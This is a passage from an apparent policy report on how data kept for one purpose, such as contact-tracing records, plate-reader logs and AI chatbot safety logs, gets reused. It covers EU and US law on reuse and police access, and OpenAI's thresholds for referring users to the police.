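The limit held, so far as the public record shows. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, announced that the government had deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for data about the May 2020 murder. Although the police had obtained nothing useful in that investigation, they will keep the data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

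### The Luca app and the Mainz police

During the pandemic, German restaurants and bars had to record who visited them, and the Luca app replaced the paper forms. Guests scanned a code on arrival, and the local health office could later warn everyone who had been there with an infected person. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), nobody could decrypt the guests' details unless the venue and the health office both agreed. Since November 2020, a federal statute had also allowed such data to be used only for contact tracing.

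On 29 November 2021, a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the health office for data from Luca, a Covid tracing app. The office obtained the details of 21 guests from the app's operator, reportedly by simulating an infection at the restaurant (The National, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). The three local authorities had arranged this new use among themselves, and the press reported it in early January 2022.

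Some politicians told people to delete the app, and several states soon ended their contracts with its operator, Culture4life, though they had reasons other than a loss of trust. Berlin's health senator said the city no longer needed Luca because there were so many infections that contact tracing had stopped in many areas, according to *Berlin does not extend contract for Luca app* (2022). In Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, the health minister, Clemens Hoch (2022), disclosed that each health office had used Luca for between zero and five tracings from April to October 2021. The system had cost the state €1.7 million. A few weeks after the scandal, Hoch still described public acceptance of the app as high. It is unclear how many people deleted it.

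It is also unclear whether the authorities broke the law. The state's data protection commissioner announced proceedings in a press release, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The commissioner called the legal position unambiguous, and the authorities conceded that they should not have used the data. Two months later the state's justice ministry, the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), reported that the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the case and found the access lawful. The minister offered to give the reasons only in a closed session.

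The Koblenz review also looked for other cases. It found no further use of Luca data, but it did find four investigations that had used paper contact lists collected under the new statute. The office approved the use of the lists in three of these, two for attempted manslaughter and one for gang theft, because it judged the crimes serious enough to outweigh the guests' privacy. In the fourth, police had used a form to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress, and prosecutors dropped the case because they could not use the evidence. Paper lists are not encrypted, and staff can hand them directly to police. Culture4life said that it often received police requests and routinely turned them down.

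Australia had a case similar to Germany's. State police forces there had accessed venue check-in records several times, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021).

### Eurodac and the Danish patient database

The EU opened Eurodac in 2003 so that member states could compare asylum seekers' fingerprints and determine which country should handle a claim. Since July 2015, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have also been able to search it when they investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. The EU's legislators made this change openly, in a 2013 regulation. The European Commission had proposed police access in 2009, dropped the idea, and proposed it again in 2012. The EU's data protection supervisor objected publicly that nobody had demonstrated the need for it.

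By Koops's definition this is hardly function creep, since anyone could watch it happen. But that openness was of little use to the people whose fingerprints were in the database. They could not vote for the legislators, and withholding their fingerprints would have endangered their asylum claims. Some asylum seekers damaged their fingertips to defeat the scanners, but they did this long before the police had access. They were mostly resisting the database's original purpose, which was to help governments return them to the country where they had first arrived.

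The 2013 regulation required police to search their own fingerprint databases first and to have reasonable grounds in a specific case. These limits did not prevent further expansion. A 2024 regulation, which has applied since June 2026, adds names and facial images, lowers the minimum age from 14 to six, and makes controlling irregular migration one of the database's purposes.

Nobody made a comparable choice about the Danish general-practice database, which gained new uses as more organisations joined. Aaen and Agger Nielsen attribute that growth to high expectations of what the data could do. Patients had never enrolled, so the scandal could not reduce participation. Instead, the database was abolished, and doctors lost the tool they had built to check their own care. Singapore's government, by contrast, had narrowed police access early enough to keep contact tracing going.

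### American licence-plate readers

Flock Safety, an American company, makes roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates. It markets them to towns for solving crimes such as carjacking and for finding missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police around the country were searching the network for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants. ICE had no formal contract with Flock. Individual officers decided each time whether to run a search for the agency.

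The story came out because the system logs its own users, and researchers obtained the records of police searches, in which officers had entered reasons such as "immigration". This kind of check depends on officers being candid. New York's Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, later examined searches in the state with the civil rights group LatinoJustice. The groups found that officers had entered vague reasons or none, and suspect that this hid some immigration searches, possibly many.

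Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) says that the company does not, and that customers own and control the data. This is compatible with what 404 Media found, since the officers who ran the searches worked for the customers. An officer doesn't always have to run a search, however. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) that police agencies commonly let the system compare every passing plate with lists from the FBI, one of which targets immigrants on behalf of ICE.

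Cities can stop using roadside cameras that individual drivers can't opt out of. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes residents who pressed local leaders to stop using the cameras because they feared mass surveillance and deportations. Woodburn, Oregon, suspended its Flock programme for 60 days in November 2025. Its 24 cameras were already off limits for immigration enforcement, and the mayor said there was no proof of abuse, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras via local law enforcement*. Like the Red Crescent workers in Syria, the city reacted to a possible use rather than a proven one. It also gave up any help the cameras had provided against car theft.

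Legal limits existed before the scandal and failed to prevent it. The American magazine Reason points out that Illinois prohibited the police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, and that Flock's own policies also ruled out that use. New York has since banned its police from cooperating with ICE, formally or informally, starting on 25 August 2026. S.T.O.P. doubts that the state can enforce the ban unless it makes officers document their searches, and wants the state to delete plate data after 48 hours.

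### Harm from reused criminal records

Nobody counted the people harmed in any of these cases. The best evidence about harm concerns criminal records. Courts and police create these records to process cases, and companies turn them into background checks and risk scores for landlords and employers. In *Criminal Data Function Creep* (2026), the sociologist Sarah Lageson interviewed people in New Jersey and examined the criminal records of 104 residents in official and commercial databases.

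Lageson found data that were wrong, data that were misleading, and data that the people concerned had no way to know about. Automated matching makes this last problem worse because it conceals where an entry came from. Many people gave up trying to correct their records. The agencies that created the data and the companies that sold them escaped responsibility.

Lageson defines function creep as the unintended use of data for another purpose, a looser definition than Koops's and closer to plain secondary use. The harm can be the same under either definition. A court file can be good enough for a clerk who knows what a dropped charge is and still mislead a letting agent. Similarly, a trained reviewer would treat a flag on an AI conversation as a reason to look further, while an employer might treat it as a finding. Lageson's study can't establish how often criminal records mislead people elsewhere,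 let alone how often AI logs would.

### Exposure notification

Google and Apple announced another contact-tracing design, called exposure notification, in April 2020. Phones broadcast random codes that change every few minutes and store the codes they receive. When someone tests positive and agrees to share, a server publishes that person's codes, and every other phone privately checks its stored codes for a match. No central record shows who met whom. The official German app used this design, and 9to5Mac, a technology news site, noted that the police could not have misused it as they did Luca, because it does not track locations.

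TraceTogether also kept its data on people's phones, so local storage alone does not explain the difference. Singapore's government held the registration details needed to read the stored signals. When a user left the programme, the government deleted those details, and nobody could then decrypt the signals the user's device had given to others. Under the Google and Apple design, no authority ever held the means to decrypt the signals. An officer who seized a phone would find a list of random codes and no names.

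In April 2021 the two companies also blocked an update to the official app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload the list of venues they had visited. The health authorities wanted the lists for contact tracing, which was the app's own purpose, so the companies' rule stopped a use that many people would have welcomed. It also let two private companies overrule a government on public health, and voters had no way to appeal the decision.

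The protection was incomplete. In 2021 the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android phones were also writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google issued a fix, and there is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. The engineers had designed the contact record with great care, but the leak came from an ordinary diagnostic log.

Participation was mostly voluntary and much lower than in Singapore. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that about 28% of people in England and Wales used the official app regularly. A design that prevents misuse evidently does not make people sign up. When Bavaria's government let its Luca contract expire in April 2022, it nevertheless preferred the official German app because that app let users protect themselves and others at once.

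### Aviation safety records

For half a century, aviation has kept some of its safety records from being used for punishment. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began inviting pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Because the FAA could also suspend their licences, it soon concluded that pilots would speak more freely to another agency. Since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and a regulation forbids the FAA to use reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

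Airlines' own reporting programmes have been more fragile. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered Comair to hand over pilots' reports in a lawsuit about a crash that killed 49 people. American Airlines' programme lapsed the same year because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on how far a report should protect its author from discipline. Of all these cases, American's comes closest to showing people withdraw from safety monitoring because they feared a second use of their reports. Unlike chatbot users, the pilots had a union that could withdraw for them and a contract that came up for renewal.

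Pilots can't opt out of the cockpit voice recorder, which exists to help investigators explain accidents. American law lets investigators publish a transcript but not the sound, and the FAA may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. But an American judge can release a recording to the parties in a lawsuit if they could not otherwise get a fair trial. In 2015 a Scottish judge ordered investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland two years earlier, killing four people. Pilots' representatives objected that this would damage safety, but the judge thought the public interest in investigating the deaths outweighed the risk.

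### Law, design and separate institutions

A legal ban was weakest when the people it bound also wanted the data. The Mainz authorities went ahead despite a statute that the data protection commissioner thought perfectly clear, and the Illinois police did so despite a state law and the supplier's policy. A ban also achieves little if an older, more general power overrides it, and Singapore's minister found that such a power overrode his own promise. The Singaporean statute of 2021 seems to have worked better. It dealt with the general power explicitly, made misuse a crime and provided for the data to be deleted. Its effect is hard to judge, though, because the police had wanted the data only once before the statute existed.

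Design protected people more effectively, provided that nobody held a usable copy of their data. Luca's two keys were a real obstacle, and may be one reason why the Koblenz review found more cases with paper lists than with the app. But the keys protected people only as long as one of the two key holders refused to unlock the data. Exposure notification did not depend on anyone refusing. AI companies can copy that design only in part, because a reviewer who investigates a suspected fraud has to be able to read the conversation.

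Separate institutions protected records when they had their own reasons to refuse access. The Mainz health office was independent of the police but helped them anyway, perhaps because it lost nothing by doing so. NASA would lose its supply of reports if pilots stopped trusting it, and Culture4life would lose its customers. This is an inference from very few cases, but it would also explain why Flock's arrangement failed, since the towns that controlled the data employed the officers who wanted to search it.

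### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often record systems drift. Most are known because something went wrong. If 20 of 1,000 record systems gained an objectionable use and the press reported all 20, a list compiled from news stories would suggest that every system drifts, when only 2% did. The cases where limits held are also a biased sample, because people chose exposure notification and aviation reporting as examples after they had become known for their protections.

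These cases could also understate how common drift is, since some drift never comes to light. In Singapore it emerged only after a member of parliament asked about it, and in the United States only after researchers obtained the search records. Private companies do not answer parliamentary questions, and public-records laws mostly do not cover them, so drift in their logs would be harder to find.

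To estimate a rate, someone would have to list record systems when they start, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then follow all of them. The Koblenz review came closer to this than the news stories because prosecutors searched for cases instead of waiting for the press to report them. But it counted only the times the police used contact data, and nobody counted the investigations in which the data would have helped but the police didn't use it.

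## What the law allows when records are reused

A company that wants to put its safety logs to a new use faces different legal obstacles in the European Union and the United States. In the EU, it must show that the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, or find a way to avoid that test. US federal law has no such general test. The main questions there are usually whether the company broke a promise to its users and, if the police want the records, whether they need a warrant.

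### Purpose limitation and the ways around it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is the provider. An employer that keeps its own copies of staff conversations is the controller of those copies.

Article 5(1)(b) sets out purpose limitation as two requirements. Controllers must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and they may not process the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A different purpose can still be compatible. Under Article 6(4), a controller has to consider:

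- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal such things as health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The regulation does not rank these factors, and the list is not exhaustive, so two careful lawyers can reach different answers. Recital 50, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds people's reasonable expectations as a factor, which brings the test close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.

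A controller can avoid the test if the person consents. Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, so a user who failed to opt out has not consented. A controller can also rely on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate for one of the aims in Article 23, which include public security and the prosecution of crime. A statute that ordered providers to report threats of violence might qualify. Even without such a statute, recital 50 recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities, unless the controller has a duty of secrecy.

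The exception for scientific research may be the most useful one for AI companies. The GDPR treats reusing data for research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards, such as using no more personal data than necessary. The recitals interpret research broadly, to include privately funded work and technological development. Anthropic's clause allowing the use of flagged chats to "advance AI safety research" could fit this exception, but it is unclear how much ordinary product development would also fit.

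### The Digi ruling

The leading case on reusing a database is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, fixed the fault and forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed Digi's data on about 322,000 people and told the company.

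The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that, in the authority's view, the failure to delete the test database had directly allowed the breach.

Digi challenged the fine, and the Hungarian court asked the CJEU whether the company had been allowed to make the copy at all. The judges held that anything a controller does with data after collecting them is further processing, even copying them into another of its own databases. The compatibility test applies only if the purpose has changed. It requires a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new processing, which must also respect customers' legitimate expectations. The judges saw a specific link because Digi had collected the data to provide a subscription service,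 and errors in the database could disrupt that service. They left the final decision to the Hungarian court but plainly thought the copying was acceptable.

Keeping the copy, however, fell under a separate principle, storage limitation, which allows a controller to keep identifiable data only for as long as its purposes require. Processing that began lawfully can therefore become unlawful. It made no difference that Digi had forgotten about the database.

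A provider that copies flagged chats into a test set for a new classifier is in much the same position as Digi. It can probably make the copy but has to delete it after the tests. The ruling also makes long retention periods somewhat harder to justify. Under European law, Anthropic would have to show a continuing need to keep flagged chats and safety scores for years.

### One flagged conversation, four new uses

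Suppose an office worker in Lyon tells a free chatbot that she has just returned from sick leave for depression. She needs to open a colleague's password-protected spreadsheet before a deadline and asks how to get past the password. A classifier flags the conversation as possible hacking, and a human reviewer decides it is harmless. The provider keeps a copy for detecting misuse. Her employer has a copy too, because it records what staff type into chatbots in order to catch leaks of customer data.

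The mention of depression complicates every new use. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, even for a purpose compatible with the original one, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The provider could try to delete the sentence first, but people reveal their health in ordinary text in ways that software may not recognise.

**Training a misuse classifier.** The provider could use the conversation to teach its classifier that a locked spreadsheet is not a cyberattack. This is arguably the original purpose, in which case the compatibility test does not apply. If it is a new purpose, its link to the original one is about as close as in Digi, and the worker might benefit because a better classifier would be less likely to flag her again. She may not have expected anyone to label her message for training, but the use would probably pass if the provider removed her name and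 deleted the training copy afterwards.

**Training a general model.** The link to misuse detection is much weaker here, because a model that gives better advice about spreadsheets does not detect more misuse. Models can also reproduce passages from their training data, which is a particular risk with a story like hers. Providers could reply that they named training as a purpose from the start, so the purpose has not changed. The dispute would then be about whether they had a valid legal basis for training on her chats.

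Without consent, a provider would usually rely on legitimate interests, which the user's interests can override. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training. It is unsettled whether they can justify training on a private conversation that the provider kept because of a safety flag. The provider's position is weakest if the user has opted out of training. Christakis found that on at least two of the five chatbots he compared, one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down silently overrides that choice for the whole conversation. Such a click can hardly count as informed consent.

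**Targeting advertisements.** This use would almost certainly fail the legal test. Advertising has no link to detecting misuse, and an advertisement for therapy could reveal the worker's illness to anyone who saw her screen. The provider would need her consent. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on its legitimate interests to personalise advertising without users' consent. Chatbot advertising has so far drawn on ordinary chat history. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, that personalisation is on by default, and that its sources include past chats if the user has also turned on memory.

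The employer recorded the conversation to catch leaks, so disciplining the worker would have been close to the original purpose if she had pasted in a list of customers. Giving her a poor appraisal because she struggles with spreadsheets has little to do with leaks, and she could lose pay or a promotion as a result. Her consent would rarely help the employer, since few employees can freely refuse such a request.

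The locked file is the difficult case. The employer could argue that getting around a colleague's password is itself a security problem, which a security tool may properly detect. A regulator might accept that argument for using the record in an investigation, but not for noting it in next year's appraisal. The answer also depends on the country, because Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt their own rules on employees' data.

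### Whether "safety and security" is too broad a purpose

A provider might avoid most of this analysis by naming a broad purpose at the start. If it collected conversations for "safety and security", it could claim that reporting users to the police, training classifiers and watching for disloyal employees were all part of the original purpose. Critics therefore object that purpose limitation restrains only companies that describe their purposes narrowly.

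An overly vague purpose already breaches Article 5 of the GDPR, because a purpose has to be "specified". In Digi, the CJEU repeated that controllers must identify their purposes by the time they collect the data and state them clearly. A 2013 joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of wording that is usually too vague without more detail. By that standard, a provider should at least say which kinds of misuse it looks for and what it may do when it finds them. The GDPR is stricter in this respect than Koops's definition of function creep, under which little that a company does can count as creep if it promised very little.

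That reading of the law is convincing, but it has practical limits. A provider can list a dozen specific purposes that together cover as much as one vague purpose. It must still show that each purpose is legitimate and requires the data, but Article 5 doesn't limit how many it can list. Regulators also have to find out what a company does with its logs. The Hungarian authority began investigating Digi only after the company reported that it had been hacked.

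Purpose limitation still helps prevent the use of records for advertising and staff appraisal, which nobody would normally call safety. It protects less against uses that resemble the original purpose, such as safety research or a gradual expansion of the threats a provider looks for.

### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The EU's 2024 AI Act will also require some companies to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants would be, even if it ran on the same model.

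The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. In both cases other law can change the minimum, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Companies that keep logs today therefore can't cite these articles as an obligation to do so.

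Once the AI Act's duties to keep logs apply, the GDPR will let companies keep personal data in the logs to comply with them. The AI Act normally sets a minimum retention period, while the GDPR requires companies to delete the data when they are no longer necessary.

The GDPR also limits how much a company should record. For most systems, Article 12 of the AI Act covers events relevant to its three aims, which need not include every word of every session. The logging scheme in *Agentic process evidence* goes well beyond that, calling for session logs that are as complete as possible, including the model's reasoning, and a signed summary that names the accountable person by login or email address. The AI Act does not necessarily require all of this.

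The AI Act's logging articles contain no general ban on using the logs for other purposes. A legal duty to keep a log for six months, for example, does not stop a manager from opening it during that time to see who works slowly. Any limit has to come from the GDPR, employment law or a contract. However, the AI Act would apply to the appraisal itself if the manager used AI for it. Systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance are on the Act's high-risk list, and employers will have to inform staff before using them.

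European courts have sometimes restricted what authorities may do with records that companies had to keep. Ferri (2023), in *Can data collected to combat serious crime be used in subsequent administrative investigations*, discusses a Lithuanian case about telecoms data that authorities had obtained to fight serious crime. The Court of Justice held that they could not reuse the data to investigate corruption-related misconduct by an official. The case concerned a directive on electronic communications, which probably does not cover most AI logs. It still shows that a law can require companies to keep records and also restrict how they are used later. The AI Act's logging articles leave such restrictions to other law.

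### American law on promises and disclosures

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(b). Some states, including California and Colorado, restrict secondary uses of consumer data. Elsewhere the main protection is a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

The FTC's case against Twitter is the closest precedent for a company reusing safety records for advertising. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, then let advertisers use them to target ads. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. The government could seek a penalty because a 2011 FTC order already barred Twitter from misleading people about privacy.

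The case depended on what Twitter had told its users. If it had said clearly from the start that it would also use the numbers for advertising, the FTC would have had much less to complain about. American law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little, whereas European law at least formally penalises vague purposes. Companies take a greater risk when they change the terms later. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, an educational company, with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected.

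The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when communications and cloud services may give outsiders the data they hold. The police need a warrant or other legal process, depending on the type of record. A provider may also, but need not, disclose the contents of communications to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception more clearly covers a threat to attack a school tomorrow than a month of violent fantasies with no date or target.

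Lawyers are still debating how the 1986 Act applies to chatbots. In a paper described by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell use the law's history to argue that it covers AI prompts. If they are wrong, AI companies would have more freedom to volunteer conversations to the police, because they would not need an emergency to do so. Even if they are right, the Act would not prevent a provider from training a model on its own safety logs, because it restricts disclosure rather than internal reuse.

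### Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the information they gave their banks and telephone companies. Under this third-party doctrine, the Constitution did not require the police to get a warrant for such records. A broad version of the doctrine would leave almost every chatbot conversation unprotected.

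In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

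Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, compared Google's location records with emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably see as their own even when a company stores them. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with a company that used it for its own business.

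Kagan's reasoning seems to fit a saved chat at least as well as a location history. But the ruling concerned location data, and the legal directory Best Lawyers warns that it does not by itself establish a constitutional interest in the content of a prompt. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), updated in September, also says it is uncertain how the ruling applies to keyword searches.

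Users have less control over oversight logs than over their location history. Kagan stressed that users consult and edit that history like a personal journal, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, called it Chatrie's property partly because he could delete it. Users can't edit a provider's abuse-monitoring copy, and most will never see the score a classifier gave them, so the government could argue that these are the company's own business records, like a bank's. But the Court had already protected phone companies' location records in 2018, although most customers didn't know they existed. The text of a flagged conversation therefore has a good claim to protection, though a bare safety score has a weaker one.

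### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

A geofence warrant is one kind of reverse warrant, in which the police start with a clue and ask a company which of its users match it. The clue could also be a chatbot prompt, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes what may be the first federal example, from September 2025. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Investigators knew only the suspect's online username, so they obtained a warrant that identified the user by this prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's response. The warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's name, internet addresses and other account data.

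That prompt probably pointed to one person. A warrant for everyone who had asked how to buy a particular poison would also cover novelists, worried parents and chemistry students. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that reverse warrants are inherently too broad because they seek information about everyone who matches. The law firm Perkins Coie reports a more moderate view from a panel of specialists, who thought courts might accept precise demands for AI chats more readily than broad lists of common search terms.

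Whether a warrant is legal depends largely on whether judges look at the database the company has to search or at the results it hands over. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a geofence warrant was unconstitutional because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer it. Colorado's Supreme Court had taken the other approach in 2023, in a case where police investigating a fatal arson asked Google who had searched for the address of the house. The judges thought the search terms narrowed the request enough to make its scope reasonable. The Fifth Circuit's approach would rule out both the Sherlock Holmes warrant and the poison warrant, since OpenAI would have to search many users' chats to answer either one. Colorado's approach would probably allow the Sherlock Holmes warrant but might not allow the poison warrant.

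A Pennsylvania case, Commonwealth v. Kurtz, went further in favour of the police. According to the Congressional Research Service, its lead opinion found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, partly because people can use a library instead. That argument looks weaker since the U.S. Supreme Court, in Chatrie, rejected the idea that using an optional feature means giving up privacy. Chatrie did not directly overrule Kurtz, however, because Kurtz was about search terms.

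The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie was valid, and the next day it sent back two other geofence cases for reconsideration, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reports. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found the later stages of the search unlawful. She noted that the police had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Until courts set firmer rules, users covered by a broad prompt warrant may depend on an AI company to resist in a similar way.

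Even if a user later proves that a warrant was invalid, American courts generally admit the evidence gathered under it if officers reasonably relied on the warrant. The trial judge admitted the location data against Chatrie on this ground, despite finding that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution.

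## Police referrals and government demands for AI conversations

Police obtain AI conversations either when a provider chooses to refer them or when a warrant, subpoena or court order compels disclosure. American law lets providers volunteer conversations in an emergency but leaves them to judge whether there is one. Companies therefore mostly set their own threshold for referrals, and OpenAI has lowered its threshold since 2025.

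### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been talking to the chatbot about gun violence. Staff closed the account but decided not to contact the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

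When the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. O'Leary's letter does not describe the conversations on either account, so readers cannot judge from it how clear the warning was.

The contextual-integrity study *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* treats the case as a question of where OpenAI set its threshold, since detection and human review had both worked. That is right about the account OpenAI banned, but OpenAI failed to detect the second account, which also shows how little a ban can achieve against someone willing to sign up again.

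Two days before the letter, Solomon and three other federal ministers had met with the company. O'Leary promised direct contacts for Canadian police, which the ministers had asked for, and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI would also periodically review the sensitivity of its automated detectors. These reviews could affect ordinary users more than any change to referrals, because a more sensitive detector means staff read more conversations, whether or not the police see them.

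Most Canadians polled by Angus Reid the following month favoured mandatory reporting. But a referral in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting, since the police already knew the attacker.

### How OpenAI's threshold moved

OpenAI publicly described its rule for police referrals in August 2025, amid news coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut and other violence reportedly linked to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, human reviewers received conversations in which someone planned to harm others and could report anyone they judged to be an imminent threat. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

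By February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its rule for referring users to police. O'Leary wrote that the company could refer users who had not discussed a target, a method or a time, because there might still be a "potential risk of imminent violence". This is a much lower standard than an imminent threat. O'Leary added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

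The shooting did not cause this change. According to O'Leary, OpenAI worked on the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months before the letter. But the public learned of the looser rule only after the killings, and not from any of the company's policies. For part of that time, OpenAI was apparently applying a lower threshold than it had described to users.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a flagged conversation can reach the police. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts. Trained staff then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.

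OpenAI staff investigate a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail and rate the overall risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Most cases that lead to a penalty end earlier, with a ban or a milder penalty.

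Reviewers need earlier conversations to see a pattern, so this procedure gives OpenAI a reason to keep records longer. One alarming message can also lead a reviewer to read many unrelated messages. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI does not mention a way to appeal a police referral.

A further post on 30 October 2026 added milder measures but, judging by press reports, left the threshold unchanged. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures might reduce the need for referrals by giving reviewers more options between doing nothing and calling the police.

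### Referrals in 2026

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not break the number down by country or outcome and gave no earlier quarter for comparison. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser threshold produced more referrals, though it probably did.

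OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that his supposed motive was to avoid child support. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

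His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This objection could apply to many referrals. Privacy is a reason to hand over as little as possible, but doing so may leave out replies that the defendant needs. A threat can look different next to the reply that came before it, for instance if the chatbot was playing along with a story.

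The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The case appears to be the one described in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, which involved a 25-year-old former financial analyst. In March he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and listed places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). A court gave him eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

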